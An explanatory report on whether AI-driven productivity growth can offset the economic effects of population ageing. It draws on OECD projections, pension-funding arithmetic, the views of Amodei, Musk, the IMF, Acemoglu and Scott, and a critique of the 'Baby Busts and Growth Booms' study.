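# Can AI make up for population ageing and pay for longer retirements?

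## How population ageing lowers income per person, and what it would take to offset it

Population ageing is a rise in the share of older people. It is happening in nearly all rich countries and a growing number of poorer ones. Most people over 65 have stopped earning, but they still need an income, medical treatment and sometimes daily care, which people still in work have to provide. Some hope that artificial intelligence (AI), software that does tasks that used to require human thought, could help a smaller workforce produce enough for everyone. AI may also speed up medical research, and if people lived longer as a result but did not retire later, there would be more years of retirement to pay for. How much AI would have to raise output depends on how much ageing lowers income per person. Economists can estimate this fairly well, because everyone who will be over 65 in 2060 is already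 an adult.

### Why populations age

Falling birth rates are the main cause of population ageing. The standard measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if a given year's birth rates applied throughout her life. In the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, the rate was about 3.4 until the mid-1960s and is now 1.5. Without immigration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its size. These figures come from the chapter on ageing and growth in the OECD's annual jobs report, *Employment Outlook 2025* (Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues, 2025). Longer lives also contribute to ageing. Life expectancy at birth in the same countries has risen by 20 years since 1950, and a 60-year-old in 2021 could expect to live another 23 years, 17.3 of them in full health.

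The change is coming so fast now because the post-war baby boomers are retiring. These large generations, born in the two decades after the Second World War, enlarged the workforce for some forty years, and the generations that followed were smaller. According to the OECD's editorial in the same volume, the number of people aged 20 to 64 in its member countries stopped growing and began to fall around 2025.

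Governments can do little to reverse population ageing within a few decades. *Enhancing productivity and growth in an ageing society* (André, Gal and Schief, 2024) traces present-day ageing largely to past births, deaths and migration. A recovery in births would make matters slightly worse at first, because a child born today will not start work for 20 to 25 years and needs support in the meantime. Even if fertility returned to replacement level by 2035, which Bassanini and colleagues consider almost certainly too optimistic, income per person in 2060 would hardly change.

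Populations are ageing worldwide, and rich countries are only the furthest along. The U.S. Census Bureau (2026), in *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060*, expects the share of the world's people aged 65 and over to rise from 10.5% in 2025 to 19.6% in 2060. Japan had the oldest population in 2025, with 29.7% aged 65 or over. By 2060, according to the bureau's *By 2060, U.S. Population Will Be Younger Than Almost Half the World's Countries* (2026), a country with that share will not be among the 25 oldest, and South Korea will lead with 41%. Africa will by then have more people over 65 than Europe. Axios reported in *Historic first* (2026) that more than 71% of humanity lived in countries with fertility at or below replacement level in 2023, up from 45% ten years earlier, and that both China and India are now below it. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in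 *Terra Incognita*, think the world as a whole is probably below replacement too, with most of the fall in fertility occurring in low- and middle-income countries. If births keep coming in lower than demographers project, countries will have fewer children to support for two decades and then fewer workers, so the burden will arrive later but be heavier.

The usual measure of that burden is the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over divided by the number of working age, here 20 to 64. Across the OECD it rose from 19% in 1980 to 31% in 2023, and Bassanini and colleagues, using the United Nations' medium population projection, expect it to reach 52% in 2060. That means the OECD had more than five people of working age for each older person in 1980, has about three now, and will have fewer than two in 2060. The working-age population is projected to shrink by 8% between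 2023 and 2060 in the OECD as a whole, by more than 30% in over a quarter of member countries, and by 46% in South Korea. UN demographers put the probability of a significant rise in the ratio at 90% or more for every member country except Israel.

### From the age of a population to its income

The dependency ratio counts people. To get from there to income takes an identity, a relation that holds by definition:

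income per person = output per worker × employed share of the population

Income per person here means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, divided by the whole population, including children and retired people. Output per worker is GDP divided by the number of people with a job. Output per worker and output per hour are the two common measures of labour productivity. The employed share, or employment-to-population ratio, is the number of people with a job divided by the whole population.

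In a country of 100 people where 48 work and each worker produces 100,000 dollars' worth of goods and services a year, income per person is 48,000 dollars. If only 46 work, it drops to 46,000 dollars unless each worker produces about 4% more. For small changes, the growth rate of income per person is roughly the growth rate of output per worker plus the growth rate of the share of people who work.

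Ageing lowers income per person mainly by reducing the share of the population that has a job. In the average OECD country, about 80% of people aged 45 to 54 are employed, compared with 29% of those aged 65 to 69. As more of the population moves from the younger group into the older one, the employed share falls, even if the employment rate at each age stays the same.

The effect of ageing on output per worker is less certain. Older workers change jobs less often, which slows the movement of labour to better firms, and older people spend more on care, where productivity rises slowly. But people saving for retirement supply capital that makes workers more productive, and a shortage of labour may lead firms to automate. Bassanini and colleagues call the net effect ambiguous and leave it out of their projection.

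Income per person can mislead because it mixes the two terms. A country can get steadily better at producing things while its income per person stands still. In *The Wealth of Working Nations*, Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2024) argue that income per person has become an increasingly poor guide to how well ageing economies perform, and they prefer output per working-age adult (aged 15 to 64 in their figures).

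### The OECD's baseline projection

Bassanini and colleagues projected both terms to 2060, assuming that policy and behaviour stay as they are. They took population figures from the UN's medium scenario. For employment, they held constant the rates at which men and women of each age enter and leave work, averaged over five recent years, excluding the pandemic. They assumed that output per worker grows by 0.7% a year, its average from 2006 to 2019, a period chosen because it covers a full business cycle. The projection therefore leaves out any AI boom, future improvements in health and education, and reforms that would keep people in work for longer.

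On these assumptions, the employed share of the population falls from 48.1% in 2023 to 46.2% in 2060. This is a much smaller change than might be expected from a two-thirds rise in the dependency ratio, partly because the total population includes children, and low fertility means there are fewer of them. Younger generations, especially women, also work more than the generations they replace. Without this generational change, the employed share would fall by a further 1.6 percentage points.

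Growth of income per person falls from 1.0% a year in 2006–19 to 0.6% in 2024–60. People in 2060 are still better off than today, but an income of 100 in 2023 grows to only about 125 at the slower rate, compared with about 145 at the faster one. The OECD calculates that income per person in its member countries will therefore be 14% lower in 2060 than it would have been at the faster rate. The slowdown starts around 2030 and is worst between 2045 and 2050, so AI has a few years to take effect before the slowdown reaches that point.

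The countries in the average differ widely. The table combines figures from the chapter with figures from the OECD (2025) country note on the United States and from notes in the same series on Germany, Italy, Spain and South Korea.

| | Old-age dependency ratio in 2060 | Change in employed share, 2023–60 (percentage points) | Growth of income per person, 2024–60 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD area | 52% | −1.9 | 0.6 |
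| United States | 45% | −0.4 | above 1.0 |
| Germany | 60% | −4.6 | 0.27 |
| Italy | 76% | −5.1 | −0.67 |
| Spain | 75% | −10.3 | 0.13 |
| South Korea | above 75% | −8.1 | 1.8 |

Growth barely slows in only two member countries, the United States and Ireland. In the United States, the share of people in work hardly falls, and it had not been adding much to growth before.

The last column reflects more than ageing, because it assumes that each country's past productivity trend continues. South Korea's employed share falls more than Italy's, but its income per person still grows by 1.8% a year because its output per worker rose fast in the past. In Italy, output per worker fell by 0.31% a year in 2006–19. That accounts for a little under half of the projected 0.67% annual decline in Italian incomes, and the shrinking employed share accounts for the other 0.36 points. If incomes kept falling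 at that rate until 2060, the average Italian would be about 22% poorer than in 2023.

### What "offset" can mean

People who ask whether AI can offset ageing may mean different things, and the answers differ by a factor of about four.

The most modest aim is to keep ageing from lowering income per person. The employed share falls from 48.1% to 46.2% over 37 years, a relative drop of 4%, which lowers growth in income per person by about 0.1 percentage points a year. If output per worker did not grow, income per person would be 4% lower in 2060; productivity growth of 0.1% a year would be enough to prevent this. The OECD area already has productivity growth of 0.7% a year, so its average income keeps rising in the baseline. An extra 0.1 points a year would bring income per person to where it would have been if the employed share had stayed at 48.1%.

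A more demanding aim is to keep income per person growing as fast as before, which would take about 0.4 points a year of extra growth in output per worker. In 2006–19 income per person grew by 1.0% a year, with 0.7 points coming from output per worker and 0.3 from a rising employed share. From now on the employed share will subtract 0.1 points a year instead of adding 0.3, and output per worker would have to make up the difference.

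If the employed share had kept rising by 0.3% a year, it would have reached nearly 54% in 2060, and the projected 46.2% is 14% below that. Only about 4 points of this loss come from an actual fall in the share. The rest is a rise that will not happen, and some of that rise could never have lasted, because women can move into paid work in large numbers only once. There is therefore a good case that 0.1 points a year is the fairer measure of the effect of ageing itself, although 0.4 points a year can be defended on the grounds that people will notice slower growth whatever its cause.

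Both numbers are rough. The higher one depends on the years chosen for comparison. The International Monetary Fund projects a slowdown of 0.5 points for the world and more for advanced economies, and Bassanini and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the fund's benchmark of 2016–18, when employment was growing unusually fast. Both numbers also depend on output per worker growing by 0.7% a year without AI, but productivity growth has been declining for decades in most member countries. If the trend without AI were 0.5%, AI would have to add another 0.2 points a year before it began to make up for ageing. If the gains began only in 2036, the extra growth would have to be about 0.6 points a year instead of 0.4 to reach the same income in 2060.

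Germany is ageing faster. Its working-age population shrinks by 22% by 2060, and its employed share falls by 4.63 points. For any starting share between 48% and 55%, this lowers growth by about 0.25 points a year, so Germany needs that much extra productivity growth to offset the effect of ageing on income. Restoring the old growth rate is far harder, because growth falls from 1.4% to 0.27% a year, a gap of more than 1.1 points. Output per worker accounts for only about 0.5 points of the earlier 1.4%; the rest came from putting more Germans to work, in part by raising the pension age. The OECD estimates that drawing on more women, older workers and migrants could lift German growth to 0.58%, and that doubling productivity growth to about 1% a year would bring it to 1.08%, which is still below 1.4%.

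In Spain the two thresholds come in the opposite order. If about 44% of Spaniards had a job in 2023, a 10.3-point fall in that share lowers growth by about 0.7 points a year. Yet growth is only 0.4 points slower than in the comparison period, down from 0.53% to 0.13%. That period included a deep slump in employment, so the old growth rate is easy to match. A country can match it and still be a good deal poorer than it would have been without ageing.

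AI does not have to close these gaps alone. Bassanini and colleagues calculated what the OECD area would gain from more people in work:

- Closing the employment gap between men and women at all ages would add 0.2 points to annual growth. It would also mean raising the employment rate of working-age women from 67% to almost 82%.
- Keeping older people in work at the rate of the best-performing tenth of countries would add about the same.
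- Migration matters less. High immigration, compared with none at all, adds 0.13 points in the median country.

If governments achieved two-thirds of the potential of all these measures, growth would reach 0.9% a year, and productivity would have to make up only the remaining 0.1 percentage points. But the largest gains come from people over 55 retiring later. A society that keeps its present retirement age, or lets retirements lengthen as people live longer, gives up much of that gain and needs AI to contribute more.

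Neither threshold shows whether pensions will stay affordable, which is what worries many people about ageing. Much public pension spending is pay-as-you-go, meaning that current workers fund it through contributions and taxes. Where pensions rise with wages, faster productivity growth raises the cost along with the revenue. Income per person could keep growing at its old rate while workers handed over a larger share of their pay every year. Bassanini and colleagues say that growth in GDP per person in their own projection probably overstates the improvement that the population as a whole will feel, because a growing share of GDP will go on pensions and health care just to maintain older people's living standards. The OECD working paper *Ageing populations, their fiscal implications and policy responses* treats the public finances separately, modelling spending, revenue and debt over the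 long term. Working out whether AI can pay for longer retirements needs a separate calculation of that kind, including the rules by which pensions rise and the taxes that fund them.

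## The main views on whether AI can make up for ageing

People give four main answers to this question. The heads of some AI companies expect machines to do so much work that the size of the workforce will stop mattering. Economists at the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expect AI to help, but only alongside other changes. Others worry that AI will destroy the jobs whose wages pay for pensions. And some economists, including the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, believe ageing is a smaller economic problem than most people think.

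### AI will more than make up for ageing

If software and robots did the work of people who retire, the number of working-age people would no longer limit how much a country can produce.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes the fullest case for this view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He describes an AI that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could work on its own for weeks, and could do anything a person can do through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies at once, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would give an ageing society a huge extra workforce that never retires.

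Amodei thinks intelligence alone is not enough, because experiments take time, data can run short, and laws and habits change slowly. He expects these obstacles to limit AI at first, but he expects AI to get around many of them later, for example by designing better experiments. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that powerful AI will speed up the development of robots and then control them, so that it can do physical work too. He thinks the economy could grow by 10–20% a year for a sustained period.

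Growth that fast would make the cost of ageing trivial. At 10% a year, an economy doubles in about seven years and would make up the 14% shortfall in the OECD's projection for 2060 in less than two. Amodei says he has heard that even an extra 0.5 to 1 percentage point of productivity growth a year would transform the projections for Social Security, the American public pension, and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. If that is right, AI would still help both programmes a great deal even if his growth forecast were ten times too high.

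The other half of the case is medical progress. Amodei expects AI to produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. People would stay well for longer, and the diseases that make old age expensive would become rarer. He expects the finances of Social Security and Medicare to be "radically improved", because the ratio of working-age to retired people would change drastically.

That last step works only if people who live longer also work longer. Someone who works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85 has 20 years of retirement for 45 years of work. Amodei thinks a lifespan of 150 is possible. Someone who lived that long and still retired at 65 would have 85 years of retirement for the same 45 years of work. They would have to retire at 110 to keep the original ratio of work to retirement.

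Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, expects instead that hardly anyone will need to work at all. On a podcast in January 2026, he advised listeners not to worry about saving for retirement, because in 10 or 20 years "it won't matter". He thinks AI and robots will make goods and services so plentiful that everyone can have what they want, whether or not they have earned it, so people will no longer need savings to buy things after their wages stop (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*).

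This would have to include medical treatment and care, which are much of what older people need. Musk has predicted that by 2030 there will be more of Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots that are great surgeons than there are human surgeons (Fortune, 2026). He admits to being more optimistic than most people, and the advice on saving depends on the other predictions coming true. He also warns that a society in which nobody's job matters could suffer unrest and a loss of meaning.

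Amodei is less confident than Musk that abundance would reach everyone without a change in how the economy works. He expects people to remain useful for some time, because a worker who does the 10% of a job that AI cannot do becomes far more productive. He thinks AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that the present economic system no longer makes sense. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might then be part of the answer.

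### AI will help, but countries also need more workers

Economists at the OECD doubt that higher productivity will be enough to make up for ageing. They judge AI by the more demanding standard of restoring the old growth rate of income per person, which would require annual productivity growth to be 0.4 percentage points higher.

Bassanini and colleagues think AI is unlikely to make up for ageing. Growth in output per hour has been slowing for decades. The digital technologies of the 1990s, which optimists about AI point to, revived it for almost twenty years in a few countries, but the slowdown continued in much of continental Europe and Asia. A large expansion of world trade also raised productivity in the 1990s, and another on that scale is unlikely. Climate change may slow productivity growth further. Average hours per worker in OECD countries have also fallen by 5.5% since 2005, so output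 per hour has had to rise just to keep output per worker the same.

Their conclusion is that countries must also bring more people into work, and they look for them in three groups.

The largest gains come from keeping older people in work. Employment rates at ages 60 to 64 vary by a factor of four between OECD countries, and at ages 65 to 69 by a factor of almost seven. Healthy life expectancy varies much less, so poor health cannot explain most of the difference. If older workers everywhere left employment as slowly as they do in the best-performing tenth of countries, ten continental European countries could add 0.4 percentage points or more to their annual growth. In France, Italy and Spain, this could cancel the whole projected slowdown. It would take a great change in behaviour, with the employment rate at ages 60 to 64 rising by at least 20 percentage points in seven of the ten.

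Countries that already keep older people in work can gain little more by raising their employment. In Japan and South Korea, more than a fifth of people over 65 have a job, and matching the best performers would add less than 0.05 points a year. South Korea is among the countries that will age most, so it has more reason than France or Italy to hope for large gains from AI.

Women are the second group. Closing the employment gap between men and women under 55 would add about 0.13 percentage points to annual growth in the OECD area. Closing the gap among people in their late fifties and sixties, while also keeping older people in work, would add 0.26 points. If women also worked as many hours as men, growth would be a further 0.16 points higher in the countries with data. But women in the OECD already do about four hours of unpaid housework and care a day, compared with about two for men,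 so either men would have to do more of it or someone would have to pay for more childcare and elderly care.

Immigration adds less to growth. With no net migration, growth in the OECD area would be only 0.06 percentage points lower than in the OECD's baseline. That baseline uses UN projections in which the typical member country gains 0.24% of its population a year through net migration, compared with 0.46% in 2021–24. The OECD's high-migration scenario raises the annual inflow to 0.61%, but it treats each country separately, and rich countries could not all reach that figure by attracting people from one another. Large inflows also require spending on housing and language teaching, and many voters oppose them.

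Bassanini and colleagues call the full potential of these measures very ambitious, and their scenario for 0.9% growth assumes that countries achieve two-thirds of it. At full potential, older workers would add 0.26 points and younger women 0.13, for a total of 0.39, and two-thirds of that is 0.26. With a little more from migration, this recovers 70% of the growth lost to ageing and leaves only the rest for AI to supply.

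They also argue against relying on productivity alone, however good AI becomes, because if few older people work, a smaller group of younger workers must produce enough for everyone. In most OECD countries, the incomes of people over 55 have grown faster than those of people aged 25 to 34 since the mid-1990s, and the risk of poverty has shifted from older people to children. Faster growth would make the burden easier to bear, but the generation that has gained least would still carry it.

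The IMF is more hopeful about Asia. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said in Bangkok on 12 October 2026 that AI could add between half a percentage point and one percentage point to growth in advanced Asian economies. Countries that achieved these gains would "more than offset the demographic pressure", according to AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026). An IMF book launched that day warns that countries such as China, Japan and South Korea could lose nearly 25% of their workers by 2050.

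A loss of that size works out to about 1.2% a year, slightly more than AI would add even at the top of Georgieva's range. Keeping total output from falling would therefore take some productivity growth from other sources. Maintaining income per person is easier, because the population is shrinking too.

Georgieva's forecast depends on countries adopting AI, and on adoption being even across the region. Krishna Srinivasan, who directs the IMF's Asia and Pacific department, said that advanced economies are more exposed to AI than emerging economies but also better placed to benefit. He thinks reforms that improve skills and productivity could bring adoption forward by a decade or more. He also said that what matters is whether AI "augments workers or automates jobs".

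### AI could make pensions harder to fund

Srinivasan's distinction matters for pensions because pay-as-you-go schemes usually collect a share of wages rather than a share of total output. If AI raises output by replacing workers, a country can become richer while its pension scheme runs short of money.

Suppose 100 workers each earn 50,000 dollars a year and pay 20% of it in pension contributions. That raises 1 million dollars, enough to pay 40 retired people 25,000 dollars each. AI then replaces 20 of the workers without reducing their firms' output, and contributions fall to 800,000 dollars. If better medicine also keeps more retired people alive, raising their number to 44, the same pensions cost 1.1 million dollars. The remaining 80 workers would have to pay 27.5% of their wages to cover this. The country is no poorer, but the 20 workers' income now goes to the owners of the firms, and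 the scheme collects nothing from them.

Wages could rise enough to prevent this. In the example, a 25% pay rise for the remaining workers would bring contributions back to 1 million dollars. Past technologies eventually raised wages and created new jobs. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. Machines took over nearly all the farm work, and people moved into factories and later offices.

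Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" the same thing happening with AI, even though he expects it to bring enormous growth. One reason is that AI improves within months, while workers need time to retrain. Another is that someone who lost an entry-level job in finance could once have tried consulting or law, but AI is learning to do all three. It could also learn many of the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones. Amodei has predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

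Amodei agrees that many companies will be slow to adopt AI, but he thinks this will only delay its effects. Economists also object that people will still have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in what they do relatively well, even when someone else does everything better. Amodei accepts the principle but thinks that people might then earn very little. Low wages would be nearly as bad for a pension scheme as lost jobs.

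In poorer countries, AI could weaken pension systems without raising unemployment figures. *Asia's Graying Workforce*, published by Development Asia and written by Arturo Martinez and four co-authors connected with the Asian Development Bank, explains how. About 66% of workers in Asia and the Pacific already have informal jobs, which often provide neither a steady income nor pension contributions. Workers who lose formal jobs to AI may move into informal ones. They would still count as employed, but the pension system would lose contributors as the number of older people rose. About 40% of older adults in the region already have no pension.

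Martinez and his co-authors also warn that up to 90% of jobs in East Asia and the Pacific are at risk of disruption. That number is much weaker evidence, because it covers all jobs except the 10% with tasks that AI complements, and so must include many that AI hardly affects.

The article also gives reasons for hope. Robots could take over heavy lifting so that older people can stay in their jobs, and mobile apps could help informal workers save for a pension. The article cites an estimate that GDP could rise by about 1.5% if older adults who are able to work more did so.

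Governments could also tax the new profits to pay for pensions, and in the example above this would raise enough money. Amodei recommends progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies. The worry about pensions is therefore partly political, because governments may not find another way to fund retirement before jobs disappear and people live longer.

### Economies have adapted to ageing before

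Other economists dispute that ageing must do much economic harm. In *The Silver Linings Of an Aging World*, Acemoglu (2026) accepts that populations are ageing fast. He notes that by 2035 the old-age dependency ratio (here measured against people aged 15 to 64) will rise from 39% to 50% in Italy and from 21% to almost 34% in China. But he sees opportunities for countries that invest in technology and adapt their institutions to longer lives, whereas the IMF has warned that output is "bound to fall".

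The share of Americans over 65 rose from 8% to 17% over the past 75 years, and Andrew Scott, an economist at London Business School, says this did not slow economic growth. He asks why the next 75 years, when the share will rise to 29%, should be different. The comparison is imperfect because women also moved into paid work in large numbers during the earlier period.

Scott argues that growth held up because a shortage of workers gives firms more reason to invest in labour-saving machines and software, and inventors more reason to develop them. His study with Acemoglu, David Autor and Keelan Beirne found that lower birth rates had left total GDP largely unchanged. In *Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum*, Prettner, Kuhn and Ludwig (2026) disagree about how convincing the study is and doubt whether its result applies to today's ageing. In Scott's view, AI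 is the latest of many labour-saving technologies, and ageing itself helps to bring them into use. He concedes that some countries, including China, face faster change than any in the past 70 years, and that technology may not make up for all of it.

Scott's other argument, made with Piot in *The Longevity Dividend* (2025), is that today's systems of health care, education, work and finance were designed for shorter lives. They do not suit a world in which many people who reach 60 live to 90. Scott and Piot say higher birth rates or more immigration would only delay the need to change these systems. In the article, published in an IMF magazine (2025), they urge readers to stop seeing an ageing society "only as a problem".

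The same criticism applies to the old-age dependency ratio, which counts everyone over 65 as dependent, however healthy they are and whether or not they work. The OECD projects 52 people over 65 for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2060. If 10 of those 52 were between 65 and 69, and people worked until 70, there would be 42 older people for every 110 of working age. The ratio would then be 38% instead of 52%, much closer to today's 31%.

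Changing the definition does not raise employment, but older people are already working more. Employment in Europe grew by 17 million over a decade, and workers over 50 accounted for 90% of the increase. More of them could work, since nearly 90% of Europeans in their late forties are in the labour force, compared with fewer than half of those in their early sixties.

Scott and Piot think that raising the state pension age improves public finances but does little to help people keep working. Many stop working because they are ill. In Britain, someone diagnosed with cardiovascular disease at 50 is 11 times more likely to leave employment. Scott and Piot cite British evidence that cutting the incidence of six major chronic diseases by 20% would raise GDP by 1% within five years and 1.5% within ten. That is about 0.15 points of growth a year over the decade, more than the 0.1 points a year that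 the falling employed share subtracts from growth in the OECD area. The extra growth would last only until the health gains had taken full effect, and it depends on finding a way to prevent a fifth of new cases.

Even on this view, governments have plenty to do. Scott and Piot want them to spend more on preventing disease, starting in childhood, and to judge health spending by the healthy years it adds. They also want retraining throughout life, laws against age discrimination, and more jobs with flexible hours and less physical strain. AI could help to tailor prevention to each person, and robots could help with care, but the plan does not depend on a breakthrough in AI.

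### The questions that divide them

The four views partly overlap. AI could greatly increase output and still leave pension schemes short of contributions, and Amodei's essays express both the hope and the fear. The OECD and Scott both want people to work longer, but they disagree about how well economies cope when the workforce shrinks. The table shows what must be true for each view to be right.

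| Question | AI will more than make up for ageing | AI will help but not suffice | AI could make pensions harder to fund | Economies adapt anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a shortage of workers speed up automation? | It need not | Perhaps, but not enough to restore growth | It need not | Yes, enough to make up for most of the missing workers |
| How much does AI add to productivity growth? | At least 0.5 to 1 point a year, and possibly far more | In the OECD area, less than the 0.4 points needed to restore the old growth rate | Any amount, if it comes from replacing workers | No particular amount, since other technologies count too |
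| Do the gains reach care work and poorer countries? | Yes, once robots are good enough | Only if adoption spreads evenly | Not enough to keep displaced workers in formal jobs | Yes, where workers are scarce |
| Does money for pensions grow with the economy? | Yes, with new taxes if necessary, unless goods become almost free | Yes, if more people work | No, because wages fall behind and governments do not tax other income enough | Yes, because people work and contribute for longer |
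| How fast does medicine improve health in later life? | Very fast | Fast enough for more people to work in their sixties | Fast enough to lengthen retirement | Fast enough for prevention to keep people in work |
| Do people retire later as they live longer? | Yes, unless machines do nearly all the work | Yes, with changes in policy | No, or they cannot find jobs | Yes, if their health and their jobs allow it |

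If AI added one percentage point to annual productivity growth, productivity could restore the old growth rate, contrary to the OECD's view. Pensions could still run short if the extra income went mainly to the owners of AI and governments did not tax it.

Retirement age matters as much as technology. If people spend most of their extra years in retirement, the OECD's and Scott's arguments are much weaker, and medical progress increases the number of pensions that AI would have to help pay for.

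## Whether a shortage of young workers speeds up automation

If firms automate more when workers are hard to find, ageing partly offsets its own economic effects, and AI has less to make up for. Andrew Scott is confident that economies will adapt mainly because of this idea. The main evidence for it is *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026), which Scott wrote with three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They found that places with low birth rates went on to produce more per adult than places with high ones.

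### How scarce labour can lead to new machines

Suppose a fruit grower can pay four pickers $25,000 a year each or rent a machine that does the same work for $120,000 a year. The pickers are cheaper, at $100,000 in total. If young people become scarce and the wage rises to $35,000, the pickers cost $140,000 and the grower rents the machine. When thousands of growers face the same choice, engineers have good reason to design better machines.

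Economic historians have used this reasoning to explain why Britain, where wages were high, industrialised first, and why the United States adopted labour-saving machines faster than Britain in the 19th century. More recently, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that ageing countries adopt robots faster, especially in industries that employ many young and middle-aged people.

Scarcity has the opposite effect when a technology helps workers instead of replacing them. A company that makes hand-held scanners for warehouses sells one per worker, so a smaller workforce means fewer sales and less reason to improve the scanner. In a 2010 theoretical paper, Acemoglu set out the general rule that scarce labour encourages technical progress if the technology is strongly labour-saving, and discourages it if the technology strongly complements labour. If AI mainly assists the people who use it, a shortage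 of young workers could slow its development.

Even with labour-saving technology, fewer workers means less output at first. Whether new machines make up for the loss depends on how strongly technology responds. In the model that Acemoglu and colleagues use, a 1% fall in the number of young workers changes total output by

−s × (1 − a/b) per cent

Here s is the share of output that these workers receive as wages, a is how fast the value of an extra worker falls as automation advances, and b is how fast the benefit of further automation shrinks. If s is 0.6 and technology does not respond (a = 0), losing 10% of these workers reduces output by 6%. If a equals b, output stays the same, and if a is larger than b, output rises. If technology complements workers, a is negative and output falls by more than 6%.

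A labour shortage can raise output by pushing companies to develop more machines. They otherwise develop too few, because they cannot collect all the benefit their customers get. The gains go mostly to owners of capital and to older, skilled workers.

### Seventy years of birth rates

Acemoglu and colleagues tested the idea on countries with more than a million people, excluding tax havens and a few countries in crisis, and on 722 American commuting zones, areas in which most residents both live and work. They used the birth rate 20 years before the start of each period instead of comparing places by workforce growth, because prosperous places attract migrants. Babies born in 1950 reached working age around 1970, and their parents could hardly have foreseen which economies would do well after that. In every comparison, they also held constant a place's income at the start and its numbers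 of younger adults (20 to 45) and older ones (45 to 70).

Worldwide, the number of births a year per 100 people fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025. In countries where this rate was lower by one birth per 100 people, output per adult aged 20 to 70 was about 25% higher 40 years later and about 34% higher after 60 years. MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026) gives these increases as 22% and 29%, but those figures are in log points, which understate large increases.

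The difference appeared only once the smaller generation reached working age, as we would expect if scarce labour caused it. The American birth rate in 1950 was 1.6 points below Mexico's, and on these estimates that accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in growth between the two countries from 1970 to 2020.

Total output hardly changed, even though the working-age population was about 16 log points smaller thirty years after the smaller generation began to reach working age. Since wages make up about 60% of output, this should have lowered total output by 9.6 log points. But total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital cannot explain, was 15 log points higher, more than enough to make up the loss.

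Between 1960 and 2020, wages rose 15 log points more in areas of the United States where the birth rate had been one point lower in 1940, after adjusting for changes in workers' age, sex, race and education. The effect is smaller than across countries because local differences in birth rates fade sooner, and so reduce the workforce by less than half as much.

Acemoglu and colleagues looked for signs that technology was responsible. Countries with lower birth rates came to export more high-tech goods, and American areas with lower birth rates shifted jobs towards industries that spend heavily on research. Both also produced a larger share of patents in information and communication technology. The results for automation patents point the same way but are too imprecise to rule out chance. Patents are also an indirect measure, because firms can use machines invented elsewhere. The researchers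 found less support for the other explanations they tested. Lower birth rates did not bring more women into work, and better schooling accounted for little of the rise in American wages.

Low birth rates make a population both smaller and older. To separate the two effects, Acemoglu and colleagues compared military and civilian deaths in the Second World War. Those who died in the military were mainly young men, while the civilians who died were of all ages. For each 1% of its 1935 population that a country lost in military deaths, its income per person in 1985 was about 9% higher. For each 1% lost in civilian deaths, it was nearly 4% lower. They conclude that firms respond to a shortage of young workers, not to a smaller population.

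This is the weakest part of the study. It covers only 31 countries, and the effect of military deaths is half as large among the 18 countries with data on age. The comparison adjusts only for income in 1935, but countries that lost many soldiers also differed in how much of their industry the war destroyed and in who governed them afterwards. A comparison of regions within France avoids some of these problems. Regions that lost more soldiers in the First World War later patented more labour-saving technology.

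### How well the result holds up

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, has made the most detailed criticism of the study. He first objects that the effect across countries shrinks as the comparison accounts for more differences between them. The table shows the estimated gain, in log points, from a birth rate one point lower. Standard errors are in brackets; an estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

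| Comparison | Basic controls | All controls | Basic controls and a separate trend for each place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, output per adult, 1970–2020 | 23 (11) | 4 (12) | – |
| Countries, output per adult, two 25-year periods | 22 (5) | 11 (6) | 9 (8) |
| US areas, wages, 1960–2020 | 15 (4) | 7 (2) | – |
| US areas, wages, two 30-year periods | 11 (2) | 8 (1) | 9 (2) |

Adding controls for countries' education, urbanisation and world region removes most of the 50-year effect. Smith argues that if these differences explain so much, others that were left out, such as the quality of a country's institutions, might explain the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that their 50-year comparison cannot separate so many influences at once. That is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that the country data cannot settle the matter. The American results are much steadier.

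Smith also objects to the claim that total output did not suffer, because failing to detect a loss does not show that there was none. He is right about the 50-year comparison. Its margin of error is about 27 log points either way, and the loss without help from technology would be only about 10, so the data are consistent with technology offsetting all of the loss or none of it. The 25-year comparisons are more precise, and in them lower birth rates were associated with total output 13 log points higher, give or take 12. With controls for region, the gain falls to 7 and could be due to chance, but a loss as large as 10 still looks unlikely.

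Smith would also rather look at income per person, which the study's appendix reports for American areas between 1980 and 2020. A birth rate one point lower was associated with wages 11 log points higher but income per person only 5 log points higher, and the income estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. The rise in wages therefore overstates the gain to the population as a whole.

The movement of talented people could also explain the American results. Boston and San Francisco had low birth rates in 1940 and fast wage growth later, but talented people also moved to such cities after 1970, and high-tech firms followed them. Smith finds it hard to believe that Silicon Valley owes much to low birth rates in 1940. Adjusting for education only partly deals with this problem, because a degree does not capture all of a person's talent. The estimates in the last column of the table deal with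 it better, because they remove any steady advantage that one city has over another. They do not remove an advantage that grew over time, as the pull of the big technology centres may have done.

### Workers are also customers

Smith doubts the mechanism as well as the measurements. A firm installs a robot only if it expects to sell what the robot makes, and a smaller population buys less. Immigration typically has almost no effect on wages, probably because immigrants spend money as well as earn it, and Smith thinks much the same is true of births. Large markets can also encourage invention. Acemoglu himself found, in a 2004 study with Joshua Linn, that population growth led drug companies to innovate more.

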